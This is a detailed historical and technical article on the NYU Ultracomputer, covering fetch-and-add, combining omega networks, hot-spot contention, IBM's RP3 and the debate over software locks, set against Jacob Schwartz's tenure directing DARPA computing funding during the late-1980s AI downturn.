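# The NYU Ultracomputer and Jacob Schwartz's cuts to AI funding at DARPA

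## Background: parallel computers, DARPA and Jacob Schwartz

The NYU Ultracomputer was a research project at New York University that ran through the 1980s and into the 1990s. Its designers wanted thousands of processors to work on one problem while sharing a single memory. Jacob T. Schwartz (1930–2009), a mathematician, had the idea for it. From late 1987 to 1989 he ran the main computing office of DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for advanced research. There he cut spending on artificial intelligence and favoured parallel hardware, while the commercial market for AI was collapsing. In *Strategic Computing*, the fullest history of the DARPA programme that he took over, Roland and Shiman (2002) write of "Jack Schwartz and the winds of AI winter". An AI winter is a period of reduced funding for AI and interest in it that follows high expectations.

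Schwartz grew up in the Bronx, entered City College at 15 and began graduate work at Yale in 1949. He and his supervisor there, Nelson Dunford, wrote *Linear Operators*, a three-volume treatise on functional analysis published between 1958 and 1970 that became a standard work. Schwartz moved to New York University in 1957 and stayed until he retired in 2005. In the mid-1960s he turned to computing. He founded the university's computer science department in 1969 and chaired it until 1977, according to *Jacob Theodore Schwartz* (Davis and Schonberg, 2011), a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences.

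He also designed a programming language, SETL, in which a programmer writes with sets and mappings, much as a mathematician would, and leaves efficiency to a later stage of translation. The first version was extremely slow. SETL's ideas outlasted the language, and Davis and Schonberg count Python among its descendants. In the early 1980s, before he cut DARPA's AI budget, he set up a robotics laboratory, where he and Micha Sharir worked out how hard it is to compute a path for a rigid body through a room full of obstacles. According to Davis and Schonberg, when he took up a new field he would quickly read its most advanced literature and then add to it.

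### Why processors have to take turns

A processor is the part of a computer that carries out instructions. A parallel computer divides one job among many processors, and its designer must decide how they exchange data. In a message-passing design, each processor has its own memory and explicitly sends data to the others. In a shared-memory design, every processor can read and write the same memory, so each can use results that the others have stored.

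Programmers tend to find shared memory easier to think about, but the processors can't all sit next to the whole memory. If P processors divide one memory among them, a given request falls outside the processor's own share with probability (P − 1)/P, according to *Handling Memory Problems*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington. With 1,000 processors, 999 requests in 1,000 have to cross a network, and the processor may have nothing to do until the answer comes back.

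A second difficulty arises when several processors update the same memory cell. Suppose a program keeps a list of tasks, and a counter holds the number of the next task to do. Processor A reads the counter and finds 7. Before A can store 8, processor B also reads 7. Both carry out task 7 and both store 8, so one update is lost.

The usual remedy is a lock. Before touching the counter, a processor must claim an extra memory cell with an instruction called test-and-set, which no other processor can interrupt. If K processors try at the same moment, one succeeds and K − 1 have to try again. This keeps the count correct, but the processors have to take turns. If each turn takes a microsecond, 1,000 processors need a millisecond to collect one task number each, and adding processors makes the wait longer. This nearly defeats the purpose of a machine designed to keep thousands of processors busy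 at once. The NYU group addressed the problem with an operation called fetch-and-add and a network that could merge simultaneous requests for the same cell.

### Three machines, one name

The word "ultracomputer" originally meant a machine whose processors pass messages rather than share memory. Schwartz had written about shared memory in the 1960s, at least a decade before anyone had the technology to build what he called Athena-class computers, in which many independent processors have access to a common memory. When he returned to parallel computing in 1978, he assumed that machines with thousands of identical processors would soon exist, and asked how to wire and program them. His 1980 paper "Ultracomputers" came out of this work and described the message-passing design.

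Schwartz connected its processors in a pattern called the perfect shuffle, after the card player's trick of cutting a deck in half and interleaving the halves exactly. One perfect shuffle puts eight cards numbered 0 to 7 in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7, and after three they return to their original order. Wires that follow this pattern give each processor a fixed number of neighbours, however large the machine is. The time taken by the important exchanges of data grows only with the logarithm of the number of processors, so doubling that number adds roughly one step. Schwartz discussed a version with 16,000 processors, for which the logarithm (to base 2) is about 14.

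He also described an ideal, the paracomputer, in which every processor can reach any memory cell in a single step, even when all of them want the same cell. Nobody can build one, because a processor or memory chip can hold only a limited number of wires. It served as a standard that practical designs could try to approach, and as a model for writing and timing programs before any hardware existed.

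NYU researchers then designed the NYU Ultracomputer, a shared-memory machine, to approximate a paracomputer. *The NYU Ultracomputer*, by Gottlieb, Grishman and colleagues, outlines the hardware for a version with 4,096 processors, assuming 1990s technology. According to the Washington slides, the name is confusing because the project set out to build Schwartz's ultracomputer, and the machine had already been named when the researchers decided to pursue the paracomputer instead.

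Allan Gottlieb, who became the project's leader, tried to sort out the terminology in "A Historical Guide to the Ultracomputer Literature", a note he called "long overdue" and which New York University dates to September 1981. Its abstract, in the NYU Ultracomputer Research Laboratory's *Ultracomputer Note Abstracts* (1990), distinguishes the message-passing ultracomputer, the idealised paracomputer and the NYU Ultracomputer, which later reports often shorten to "Ultracomputer". Fetch-and-add had also changed names, beginning as NEWVAL and then becoming "replace-add" for a while.

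The New York Times obituary, *Jacob T. Schwartz, 79, Restless Scientist, Dies*, says that Schwartz designed the Ultracomputer. That is right for the machine described in the 1980 paper but only partly right for the one NYU built. Davis and Schonberg write that the project went forward under Schwartz's guidance "together with Allan Gottlieb". In the laboratory's list of notes, Gottlieb is an author of 15 of the first 36 and Schwartz of four, which suggests how the early work was divided. Gottlieb was the principal investigator when the project reported to the US Energy Department in October 1992 (Gottlieb 1992, *Ultracomputer Research Project*). Schwartz seems to have supplied the concept, and Gottlieb seems to have run the project that built a modified version of it.

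### DARPA's plan for intelligent machines

DARPA does little research itself. Its programme managers choose and fund projects at universities and companies, which gives a few officials a lot of influence over a young field. From 1962 the agency funded computing through its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO).

In October 1983 DARPA published *Strategic Computing*, a ten-year plan for what it called "machine intelligence technology". The plan is arranged as a pyramid, with infrastructure such as networks and chip-making services at the bottom. The next layers are microelectronics and then new computer architectures, many of them parallel. The AI layer above them covers vision, speech, the understanding of ordinary language, and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Military applications are at the top, one for each service: a self-driving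 vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help Navy commanders manage a battle.

The AI in the plan depended on the parallel hardware. According to Roland and Shiman, planners estimated that the self-driving vehicle would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules, running at 7,000 rules per second. Expert systems at the time had about 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 per second. For vision, the vehicle's computer would have to execute 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, while ordinary machines managed 30 to 40 million. All the hardware had to fit into a space of no more than 15 cubic feet.

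DARPA proposed to spend $50 million in fiscal 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986, and about $600 million over the first five years. The programme actually spent money more slowly, with only $68.2 million spent in 1985, largely because some of its work had moved to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Roland and Shiman put the extra spending on computer research over the decade to 1993 at $1 billion.

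The plan's two leading figures disagreed from the start about how to carry it out. Robert Kahn, the IPTO director who conceived it, expected better chips to allow better computers, which would allow better AI and then useful machines. Robert Cooper, who headed DARPA and had to secure the money from Congress, wanted the applications to come first and drive the development of the technology. Cooper largely got his way. As Roland and Shiman point out, this meant that engineers had to start designing the vehicle and the pilot's assistant before the AI that both depended on existed. An earlier draft of the plan had conceded that success would need "technological breakthroughs", which cannot be scheduled.

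### What Schwartz inherited

Saul Amarel, an AI researcher from Rutgers University, took over from Kahn in September 1985. In 1986 he merged IPTO with another DARPA office, Engineering Applications, to form the Information Science and Technology Office (ISTO), which controlled about three quarters of the Strategic Computing budget. He then spent much of his time defending that budget.

Congress had already ordered cuts in defence research when Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act in December 1985, which imposed automatic reductions in federal spending. He exempted military personnel and missile defence, so the rest of the Defense Department had to take larger cuts. Between January and July 1986, the combined budget of the offices that became ISTO fell 31 percent, from $244.5 million to $169.4 million.

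AI fared rather well in these cuts. Within Strategic Computing, funding for parallel architectures fell from nearly $40 million in January to under $25 million by August, and then to $20.7 million for fiscal 1987. The AI programme was cut by about 8 percent, from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, and rose to $22.9 million in 1987. The cuts came more than a year before Schwartz arrived, and the largest fell on parallel architectures, the programme he would later favour.

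AI lost more than the budget lines show, though. Stephen Squires, who managed the architectures programme, protected the prototype machines, cutting their funding by less than 4 percent, and cut everything else in his programme by 86 percent. Much of the money he cut was for software and for buying the new machines for other people to use. Some of the application projects, including the self-driving vehicle, never received the parallel computers they had been counting on.

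Amarel still left behind a large operation, with 153 projects at 91 institutions, and some of them worked. An expert system that tracked the readiness of ships at the Navy's Pacific headquarters could do in 90 minutes what took the staff 15 hours. The general-purpose tools were doing less well. DARPA had originally hoped for a generic expert system, a shell that users could fill with rules on any subject, and was paying two young California companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build it. In October 1986 the programme manager responsible asked for another $5.4 million for Teknowledge alone. But Amarel, who believed in AI as firmly as anyone at the agency, had come to doubt that generic systems would work and preferred to fund systems that did one particular job.

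Private investors were losing patience too. Many AI programmers of the early 1980s worked on Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run the programming language Lisp. By 1987 the market for them was collapsing because general-purpose workstations had become more powerful. Start-ups that sold expert-system tools were releasing products more slowly than their backers had expected. In 1987 and 1988 the four young companies that had led the American expert-systems business all lost money and cut staff. Symbolics, a maker of Lisp machines and the biggest company in AI, also declined. Teknowledge merged with another firm in 1989.

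Some people in the field had worried about this for years. In a discussion printed in AI Magazine (1985), a panel that included DARPA's Ron Ohlander considered whether agencies would keep funding pure research if AI became a commercial success, and what each researcher should do to survive "in case of problems". DARPA had also stopped funding a branch of AI before. In 1976 it withdrew all support for speech recognition for lack of progress, then brought the subject back in the 1983 plan.

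Schwartz came to the job almost by accident. He first dealt with DARPA as an applicant, seeking Strategic Computing money for the Ultracomputer. He got to know Kahn and then Craig Fields, a senior official who more or less ran the agency for some months in 1987. Fields put him on the programme's advisory committee. When Amarel was due to leave, Schwartz helped Fields look for a successor, but the chosen candidate suddenly backed out and Fields recruited Schwartz instead. Schwartz had also spent a summer in the early 1980s as a consultant to Thinking Machines, a parallel computer maker supported by DARPA. Its founder, W. Daniel Hillis, told The New York Times that Schwartz asked for the manual to the company's first machine, learned that there wasn't one, and wrote it himself.

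Accounts disagree about when Schwartz started at DARPA. Some say 1986, which can't be right because Amarel was running ISTO then. The New York Times says he spent a single year there in the mid-1980s, while *Jacob T. Schwartz* (Mishra, 2011), a tribute for the National Academy of Engineering, gives 1987 to 1989. Roland and Shiman's chapter on AI has him succeeding Amarel in September 1987, but their chronology gives November, so his start can't be dated more precisely than late 1987. He stayed until September 1989.

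The worst of the budget crisis was over by the time Schwartz cut AI funding. Strategic Computing received $102.3 million in fiscal 1987 and $132 million in fiscal 1988, the most it ever received in one year.

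## How the Ultracomputer served many processors from one memory

The NYU group wanted thousands of processors to update the same memory cell without waiting for one another. In theory, their design did this with an instruction that never has to be retried and a network that carries out part of that instruction before it reaches memory.

### An instruction in place of a lock

Fetch-and-add, written F&A(V, e), returns the old value of memory cell V and adds the number e to the cell, and no other processor can intervene between the two steps. If V holds 10, F&A(V, 3) returns 10 and leaves 13 in the cell. Replace-add, the early version, returned the new value, 13. Kruskal, Rudolph and Snir (1986), in *Efficient Synchronization On Multiprocessors With Shared Memory*, write that the change simplified the hardware. They add that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had independently considered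 such an operation and rejected it because he thought it inadequate for coordinating processors.

When several processors call fetch-and-add at the same moment, they get the same results as if they had gone one at a time, in some order. Suppose V holds 10, processor A calls F&A(V, 3) and processor B calls F&A(V, 4). If A counts as first, A receives 10 and B receives 13. If B counts as first, B receives 10 and A receives 14. A and B never both receive 10, and V ends at 17 either way, so neither update is lost. Either order may occur, so a programmer has to write code that is correct under both.

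This is enough to divide a loop among processors. Suppose a program must repeat a calculation for each of 10,000 independent rows of a table. A shared counter, Next, starts at 0. Each processor executes F&A(Next, 1), works on the row whose number it receives, and repeats until it receives a number of 10,000 or more. Each row is processed exactly once. A processor with a slow row returns for its next one later, which balances the work. Unlike processors that lose a test-and-set, each one gets a row to work on as long as any remain. The University of Washington slides, which are otherwise critical of the Ultracomputer, list this shift from protecting data to allocating work as one of its good ideas.

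### A queue that many processors can use at once

A counter works when the programmer knows all the tasks in advance. But an operating system has to handle new tasks that programs create as they run, so it needs a queue to which some processors can add items while others remove them. Gottlieb, Boris Lubachevsky and Larry Rudolph designed one based on fetch-and-add.

Their queue is a row of slots that wraps around, so that slot 0 follows the last slot. Two shared counters mark the places for the next insertion and the next deletion. To insert an item, a processor adds 1 to the insertion counter, divides the number it gets back by the number of slots, and writes to the slot whose number is the remainder. In a queue with eight slots, processors that receive 6, 7 and 8 write to slots 6, 7 and 0. Processors that remove items use the deletion counter in the same way. Many insertions and deletions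 can therefore happen at once, each at its own slot.

Two operations can still need the same slot at the same time. One processor may try to remove an item before another has finished writing it, or the insertion counter may return to a slot before a processor has emptied it. Each slot therefore has its own rule for taking turns, so processors wait only for others using the same slot.

The queue must also detect when it is full (overflow) or empty (underflow). A single count of items would be unreliable while operations are under way, so the algorithm keeps two. An insertion raises the upper count before it begins and the lower count after it finishes. A deletion lowers the lower count before it begins and the upper count after it finishes. The upper count therefore includes every slot that might be in use, and the lower count includes only items that are ready and unclaimed. Insertions check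 the upper count against the number of slots, and deletions check the lower count against zero.

To check for a free slot, a processor tests a count, adds 1 to it, and tests the result. Suppose a queue with eight slots holds seven items and three processors try to insert at once. All three read the upper count, find 7, and go ahead. Each then adds 1 with fetch-and-add, and they receive 7, 8 and 9. The processor that received 7 gets the last free slot. The other two can tell that they have exceeded the limit, so each subtracts the 1 it added and reports that the queue is full. Deletion uses the same steps in reverse. A processor reads the lower count, subtracts 1 if it is above zero, and adds the 1 back if it finds that others had already claimed the last item.

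The first test keeps processors from blocking one another when the queue is full. The second test catches every mistake on its own, but without the first, processors that kept retrying would repeatedly push the count over the limit and pull it back. When a deletion made room, the count might still be too high each time a processor checked it, and no processor could insert an item. With the first test, processors leave the count alone until it shows a free slot.

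Programmers of today's multicore chips have a similar problem. Many queues rely on compare-and-swap, an instruction that changes a cell only if it still holds the expected value. Nikolaev and Ravindran (2022) explain that these queues scale poorly because processors have to repeat failed attempts, which led other designers to use fetch-and-add at the most contested points.

The instruction removes the lock, but if 1,000 processors use it on one counter, 1,000 requests still travel to the same piece of memory. If the memory has to handle the requests one at a time, the processors wait for the memory instead of the lock.

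### The omega network

Connecting each of 4,096 processors directly to each of 4,096 memory modules would take nearly 17 million links. The NYU group instead chose an omega network, which uses small switches with two inputs and two outputs. A network for N processors has log₂ N stages, so doubling the number of processors adds one stage. Each stage has N/2 switches. Eight processors need three stages of four switches, and 4,096 need 12 stages of 2,048, or 24,576 switches in all.

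Each stage routes a message by one bit of its destination. In a network for eight processors, a message to memory module 6, which is 110 in binary, leaves by the output marked 0 at one stage and by the output marked 1 at the other two. Exactly one path connects each processor to each module, and no central controller has to plan the traffic. Consecutive memory addresses lie in different modules, so a program that works through a long list spreads its requests over all the modules.

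*Comparing and Improving Centralized and Distributed Techniques for Coordinating Massively Parallel Shared-Memory Systems* (Freudenthal 2003), an NYU thesis that Gottlieb supervised, explains two further design choices. A processor can send a new message before the last one has arrived, and a switch queues a message when another is using the output it needs. A Burroughs design discarded one of the two messages instead. Without either feature, the traffic the network can carry grows no faster than N/log N, but with both it can grow in proportion to N, provided the requests spread out evenly.

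Roland and Shiman credit Schwartz with this network, apparently by mistake. Duncan Lawrie described the omega network in 1975, for machines in which many processors execute the same instruction in step. In *New York University (NYU) Ultracomputer* (1982), the designers Gottlieb, Grishman and colleagues credit Schwartz with the ideal paracomputer, but call their own network an "enhanced omega-network" whose novelty lies in its switches and interfaces. The 1983 design paper by Gottlieb and colleagues also lists "omega-network" among its keywords, as an existing type. The confusion is understandable, because the wires between the stages follow the perfect shuffle, as in Schwartz's message-passing design.

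### Combining requests on the way

The first enhancement is an adder in each memory module. A processor only has to send the address, the number to add and a code for "add", and the module returns the old value and stores the sum. If the processor did the addition itself, it would need at least two trips, one to fetch the value and one to send back the result, and something would have to keep other processors from accessing the cell in between.

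The second enhancement is combining, which takes place in the switches. Suppose V holds 100, and F&A(V, 5) and F&A(V, 3) meet in a switch on the way to memory. The switch:

1. adds 5 and 3, forwards the single request F&A(V, 8), and stores the 5 along with a note of where the two requests came from;
2. waits while the memory module returns 100 and keeps 108 in V;
3. sends 100 back as the answer to the first request, and 100 + 5 = 105 as the answer to the second.

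Both processors get the values they would have got if the memory had added the 5 first and the 3 second, but the memory has done one addition instead of two.

Switches can merge requests that have already been combined. Suppose four processors each call F&A(V, 1) while V holds 100. In the first stage, two switches each merge a pair of requests into F&A(V, 2) and store a 1. In the next stage, a third switch merges those two requests into F&A(V, 4) and stores a 2. Memory returns 100. The third switch sends 100 to one of the first two switches and 102 to the other, and they send 100, 101, 102 and 103 to the four processors. With 4,096 processors, 12 rounds of merging can reduce 4,096 requests to one, and the switches then turn the single reply into 4,096.

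If every processor addresses the same variable at once, the machine can satisfy them all in the time it needs for one request, according to the laboratory's abstract of an early paper by Gottlieb, Lubachevsky and Rudolph in the NYU Ultracomputer Research Laboratory notes. A request passes through 12 stages in each direction, and more in a bigger machine, so the time for one request grows with the machine's size. The saving is still large. In a later NYU design that Freudenthal simulated, a memory module could accept one message every four clock cycles, so 4,096 separate requests would keep one module busy for 16,384 cycles. With perfect combining and no other delays, the exchange would take a few dozen cycles.

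Switches can also combine operations other than addition, including test-and-set, swapping two values and taking the smaller of two numbers. Kruskal and colleagues treat every request as a rule for changing a value, and a switch merges two requests by forwarding the rule "do the first, then the second". Reading a cell amounts to adding 0, so two reads become one read and both processors get the same value. If a read and a write meet, the switch can forward only the write, and in some cases it can answer the read with the value about to be stored.

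A switch can combine even a mixture of additions and multiplications, because each request has the form ax + b and the switch needs to forward only the two numbers a and b. "Add 5" followed by "double" becomes 2x + 10. If V holds 100, memory returns 100 and stores 210, and the switch can work out that the second processor should receive 105. To include division, a request has to carry four numbers. Combining loses some accuracy because it can change the order in which the computer rounds its results.

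They also prove that combining is correct, meaning that the replies and the final contents of memory are always ones that a machine without combining could have produced. To avoid idling during the long trip to memory, a processor in the Ultracomputer can send further requests before earlier ones have come back. These may take effect in an unexpected order, which the proof doesn't rule out. The NYU software therefore makes a processor wait for each answer when it uses data that other processors may change.

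### Hot spots

Without combining, a busy memory cell slows down even processors that aren't accessing it. Gregory Pfister and Alan Norton of IBM studied this problem while the company was designing a similar machine. *Distributing Hot-Spot Addressing in Large-Scale Multiprocessors* (Yew, Tzeng and Lawrie, 1987) restates Pfister and Norton's limit with a short derivation.

Suppose that N processors share N memory modules, that each processor sends r requests per memory cycle, and that each module can serve one request per cycle. A share h of all requests goes to one cell, the hot spot, and the rest spread evenly. The module with the hot spot receives Nrh requests for that cell and r(1 − h) ordinary ones. The total can't exceed 1, so each processor can send at most

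1/(1 + h(N − 1))

requests per cycle. If 1 percent of requests go to the hot spot, the limits are as follows.

| Processors | Most requests each can send, per cycle | Total for the machine, per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.61 | 39 |
| 512 | 0.16 | 84 |
| 4,096 | 0.02 | 98 |

With 512 processors, the memory runs at about 16 percent of its full rate. Going from 512 to 4,096 processors raises the total by only about a sixth, and no number of processors can raise it above 1/h, which is 100. Yew and colleagues write that in most applications the share of requests to such cells is typically under 10 percent, so it could be well above the 1 percent assumed here, and the slowdown much worse.

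The limit given by the formula applies to all requests, including the 99 percent that go elsewhere, because the queues in the switches have a fixed length. When requests arrive at the hot module faster than it can serve them, the queue in front of it fills up. The two queues that feed this one can't send anything on, so they fill up too, then the four behind them, and so on back to the processors. Because every processor has a path to every module, this tree of full queues reaches every switch in the first stage. A message to an idle module gets stuck if its path shares a queue with the tree. Pfister and Norton (1985), in *"Hot spot" contention and combining in multistage interconnection networks*, named this effect tree saturation. According to Freudenthal's account of their work, hot-spot traffic of only 5 percent substantially delayed unrelated requests.

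Combining merges requests for the hot cell before they can fill the queues. Pfister and Norton found it effective. It can't remove the slowdown altogether, because a processor may have to wait for its answer before it can continue. Yew and colleagues calculate that when 8 percent of the requests from 1,000 processors go to a hot spot, and each processor stops until its hot request returns, a combining network can reach at most about 40 percent of the full rate. By the formula above, a network without combining could reach little more than 1 percent.

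Combining also works better the more often requests meet at a switch. Two can merge only if the second arrives before the first has left. If all 4,096 processors address one cell and only half of the requests find a partner at each stage, each stage passes on three quarters of what it receives. The misses add up from stage to stage, so about 130 requests reach memory instead of one, though that is still far fewer than 4,096.

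Researchers disagreed about how serious this was. According to the Washington slides, Gyungho Lee, Clyde Kruskal and David Kuck showed that combining would not cure hot spots in large networks, and that the 64-processor network in which it had seemed to work was "a lucky case". The slides conclude that the whole idea failed. The research on combining supports a milder conclusion. Yew and colleagues trace the problem to switches that can merge only a limited number of requests at a time. A later analysis, *On the effectiveness of combining in resolving "hot spot" contention*, found merging in pairs "slightly too restrictive" for very large machines and suggested ways around it. The cost of the more complicated switches was a separate and arguably stronger objection.

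### Predictions from simulated machines

The NYU group made its case for thousands of processors before any machine of that size existed. The 1983 paper by Gottlieb and colleagues outlines the hardware and gives calculations of how the network should perform. It also includes a sample of scientific programs that the group had rewritten for parallel execution and run in simulation. *Comparing the NYU Ultracomputer with other large-scale parallel processors*, a technical report from the project, describes the machine with 4,096 processors as "proposed".

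The programs came from real scientific work. According to the laboratory's abstracts, they included a simulation of molecules in equilibrium, a model of blood flow, a two-dimensional model of the atmosphere and a standard step in the analysis of large matrices. The researchers ran them on WASHCLOTH, a simulator Gottlieb had written, and measured how running time changed with the number of processors and problem size. For the molecular program, Malvin Kalos, Gabi Leshem and Lubachevsky predicted high efficiency on machines with up to thousands of processors.

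WASHCLOTH simulated a paracomputer, in which memory requests never delay one another. It could show whether a program had enough independent work for thousands of processors, but not whether a real network could keep them supplied with data. Marc Snir wrote an extension, NETSIM, that added delays to requests for shared data. An exact simulation of the network would have taken far too long, so NETSIM used a probabilistic model with rough estimates of how fast the parts would be. Snir warned that it would therefore not accurately measure a real machine's performance.

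The early studies also did not simulate processors waiting for an event. Such processors often read one cell over and over until its value changes, so for a while all their traffic goes to a hot spot. In *Comparing the Performance of Centralized and Distributed Coordination*, NYU researchers later called this omission "perhaps surprising." When Freudenthal simulated this case for machines with up to 2,048 processors, requests took much longer than expected, even with combining. Too few of them merged in the stages near the processors, and the rest piled up in queues closer to memory. It was 2003 before he found that changes to the switches could shorten the delays considerably.

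## The machines built at NYU and IBM, and later use of their ideas

NYU designed a machine with 4,096 processors, but the machines it built were much smaller. The first prototype, in the 1980s, had eight processors on a bus, a single set of wires that they all shared. It had fetch-and-add in hardware but no network of switches that could combine requests. The second machine, Ultra III, added one. The NYU Ultracomputer Lab's *The NYU Ultracomputer Project* describes Ultra III as 16 processors and 16 memory modules joined by custom combining switches.

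Ultra III grew slowly. Gottlieb reported in October 1992 that four processors were working. Dickey (1994), one of the two designers of the switch chips, reported twelve by May 1994 in the thesis *Systolic Combining Switch Designs*. A network for 16 processors needs 32 switches, while the full design needed 24,576. Each switch took eight chips in 1992, so the full network would have needed nearly 200,000 chips at that density. Denser chips would have reduced the number, and Dickey's group had prepared a version for networks of up to 256 processors.

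The Energy Department paid for the switches, and the National Science Foundation paid for building the machine around them. The chip maker AMD donated the processors. NCR, a computer manufacturer that Gottlieb advised, was preparing to make the next generation of switches. Several other companies donated workstations, mostly because of the group's work on the free C compiler GCC. The group needed a good compiler for Ultra III, so it started improving GCC and became the main maintainer of the part that generates machine code. Gottlieb also asked DARPA to pay for a 256-processor Ultracomputer, with AMD again supplying the processors, but Gottlieb's later account of the project lists only the 8- and 16-processor machines.

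Both machines ran Symunix, NYU's parallel version of Unix. In many Unix systems of the time, much of the kernel (the core of the operating system) ran under a single lock, so processors that needed its services had to take turns. Symunix avoided such bottlenecks wherever possible, and let programs do some jobs themselves that would normally require a call to the kernel. In October 1992, nine years after the design paper, the group had yet to do the important experiment of running real programs on real hardware with and without combining.

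### IBM's RP3

IBM got further than NYU in the size of its machine, but not in combining. An IBM task force proposed a large parallel computer in the winter of 1982–83, and Pfister's group began designing RP3 the following autumn. According to *Experience Developing the RP3 Operating System* (Bryant, Chang and Rosenburg, 1991), IBM's management agreed to fund it in October 1984. By March 1985, according to Roland and Shiman, DARPA had selected IBM, working with NYU, to build a machine with 512 processors. RP3's debt to NYU is well documented. Kevin McAuliffe co-wrote the 1983 Ultracomputer paper and the 1985 papers on RP3, and IBM's original plans included a contract for NYU to supply an operating system based on Symunix.

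IBM completed a 64-processor prototype in October 1988 and ran it until March 1991. It fell short of the design in several ways.

| | Planned | Built |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 512 | 64 |
| Requests merge in the switches | Yes | No |
| Memory requests a processor could have under way | 8 | 1 |
| Clock rate | About 20 MHz | 7 MHz |
| Instructions per second, per processor | 2.3 million (peak) | 0.75 million |

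Bryant and colleagues write that the combining switch was beyond the technology available at the time. RP3 was the largest machine to come out of NYU's ideas, but it was never used to test combining, the most distinctive of them. It did have fetch-and-add, but each memory controller carried out the operations one by one.

Its memory also differed from NYU's. Each processor had an 8-megabyte module beside it, which every other processor could reach through the network. A processor could read its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data, in one unit of time. Reading the module beside the processor took 12 units, and reading a distant module took 20. Programmers could keep data close to one processor or spread it evenly over all the modules.

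The first attempt to start the operating system on all 64 processors took two and a half hours, because the kernel's code sat in a single memory module and processors waiting for locks kept fetching instructions from it. The programmers cut this to about eight minutes by spreading the kernel over the modules, using the caches and reducing the traffic from waiting processors. They had not seen a comparable slowdown on four or eight processors.

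After that, RP3 had little trouble with hot spots. Bryant and colleagues measured only insignificant delays from tree saturation, contrary to the predictions. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the predictions assumed processors with up to eight requests under way. The prototype's processors could have only one, so they couldn't load the network heavily enough to saturate it.

Without much effort, programmers got scientific programs to run about 40 times as fast on 64 processors as on one. A program that counted prime numbers ran 57 times as fast. Its author gave each processor its own range of numbers in its own local memory, and used fetch-and-add to add up the totals. Bryant and colleagues admitted that the same division of work would have suited a message-passing machine. But they thought shared memory was easier, because a programmer could get an existing program running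 first and then reorganise only the parts that limited its speed.

IBM eventually chose Mach over Symunix. Mach came from Carnegie Mellon University and already ran on IBM workstations with the same processor. Most Unix services in this version of Mach ran on a single processor, the kind of bottleneck Symunix was designed to remove. The IBM programmers had expected to replace the queue of waiting jobs with one based on fetch-and-add, but found they didn't need to. Their users ran long calculations, usually one user at a time, and rarely called the operating system, so Symunix might have been more useful on a machine shared by many people.

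Many people considered RP3 a failure. For its first year and a half it had no hardware for floating-point arithmetic, which most scientific programs depend on. Adding that hardware made typical floating-point code 40 times faster, but by then IBM was selling a workstation whose single processor did such arithmetic faster than all 64 of RP3's together. Bryant and colleagues blame the long development of custom chips, during which ordinary microprocessors kept doubling in speed every year or two. They also think people would have judged the project more kindly if IBM had not claimed at the start to be building the world's fastest computer.

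DARPA partly funded the work under contract N00039-87-C-0122 for "Multi-processor System Architecture". Roland and Shiman attribute the end of its support to IBM's refusal to supply copies of the machine to other researchers, rather than to technical failure. Bryant and colleagues were instead explaining why users lost interest, so both explanations may be right. But even if IBM had agreed to supply copies, it would have been supplying a slow machine by 1990.

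### The case against combining switches

Pfister and Norton estimated that combining would make a network 6 to 32 times as large or expensive. After building one, Dickey concluded that the cost was "much less than is widely believed". She was defending her own design, but she had working chips, while the IBM estimate was made before anyone at the company had tried to build the switch.

To keep the NYU chips fast, the designers restricted merging in two ways, so fewer requests were merged. A request could not merge with the one at the front of a queue, which might be about to leave, because adding two numbers and sending the result in the same clock cycle would have slowed the whole switch. The switch also merged only requests that had arrived through the same input.

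A more basic objection was that software could prevent most of the hot spots. Mellor-Crummey and Scott pointed out in *Synchronization Without Contention* (1991) that the argument for combining rested mainly on processors that wait for a lock by repeatedly reading the same cell. They designed a lock that lets each processor wait on its own cell.

Each processor keeps a small record, containing a flag, in memory that it can read without using the network. To join the queue for the lock, it swaps its record's address into the lock in one indivisible operation that returns the address of the record previously last in line. It writes its own record's address into that earlier record, then repeatedly checks its own flag. The processor ahead changes that flag when it has finished with the lock. Each processor uses the network a small, fixed number of times, however many others are waiting.

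Mellor-Crummey and Scott tried this on a BBN Butterfly, a commercial machine whose shared memory was divided among its processors. With 60 processors competing for a simple test-and-set lock, messages to the part of the machine that held the lock took 1,420 percent longer than on an idle machine. With the new lock, they took 4 percent longer.

The method would not work on the Ultracomputer. Each processor's local memory was only for private code and data, so no other processor could change a flag there. All the shared memory was on the far side of the network. Mellor-Crummey and Scott called this layout a "dance hall" and argued against building more such machines. To show its effect, they made the Butterfly's processors go through the network even for flags in their own memory, and timed barriers, which are points in a program that every processor must reach before any may continue. The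 time for a barrier grew with the logarithm of the number of processors when flags were local, but in direct proportion to that number when they were not.

Mellor-Crummey and Scott accepted that a combining network would be faster. It could complete a barrier in a fixed number of steps if all the processors arrived together, and it might help with bursts of requests unrelated to waiting. They doubted that these benefits were worth the network's price. RP3 had memory beside each processor, so it could have used their lock without combining.

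### NYU's reply

The NYU group conceded part of the argument almost at once. In his 1992 report, Gottlieb accepted that waiting on local memory works, and added that one bit per processor is enough. Each processor watches its own bit, called a "trigger". When another processor sets the bit, the first one reads ordinary shared memory to find out what happened. Such a bit might be much simpler to build than a full local memory that other processors can write to, and Ultra III already had an operation that could support it. The group wrote a library of triggers and tried it on a 128-processor BBN machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

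Eleven years later, Freudenthal and Gottlieb (2003) defended combining itself in *Comparing the Performance of Centralized and Distributed Coordination*. They changed the switches to shorten the delays that Freudenthal had found when every processor polls one cell. In simulations of the original switches with 2,048 processors, a request took 306 cycles with this polling, compared with 24 when requests were spread evenly. The switches could keep records of only eight merged requests at a time, and raising this limit to 100 cut the delay to 168 cycles.

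The next improvement was to shorten the queues. If a switch treats its queue as full once it holds two merged requests, later arrivals have to wait in earlier stages, where they can merge with others, instead of piling up near memory. This cut the delay to 118 cycles. The limit had little effect on ordinary traffic, which rarely produces merged requests.

With these changes, Freudenthal and Gottlieb compared an NYU lock with one by Mellor-Crummey and Scott. Both locks admit either any number of processors that only read the data or a single one that changes it. In the NYU version, a reader gets in with one fetch-and-add when no writer is present, and the network can merge the requests of many readers. With readers alone, the NYU lock was as much as ten times faster in some tests, and it often did as well with a few writers. With writers alone, Mellor-Crummey and Scott's software lock performed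 better, because writers have to go one at a time and so gain nothing from merging.

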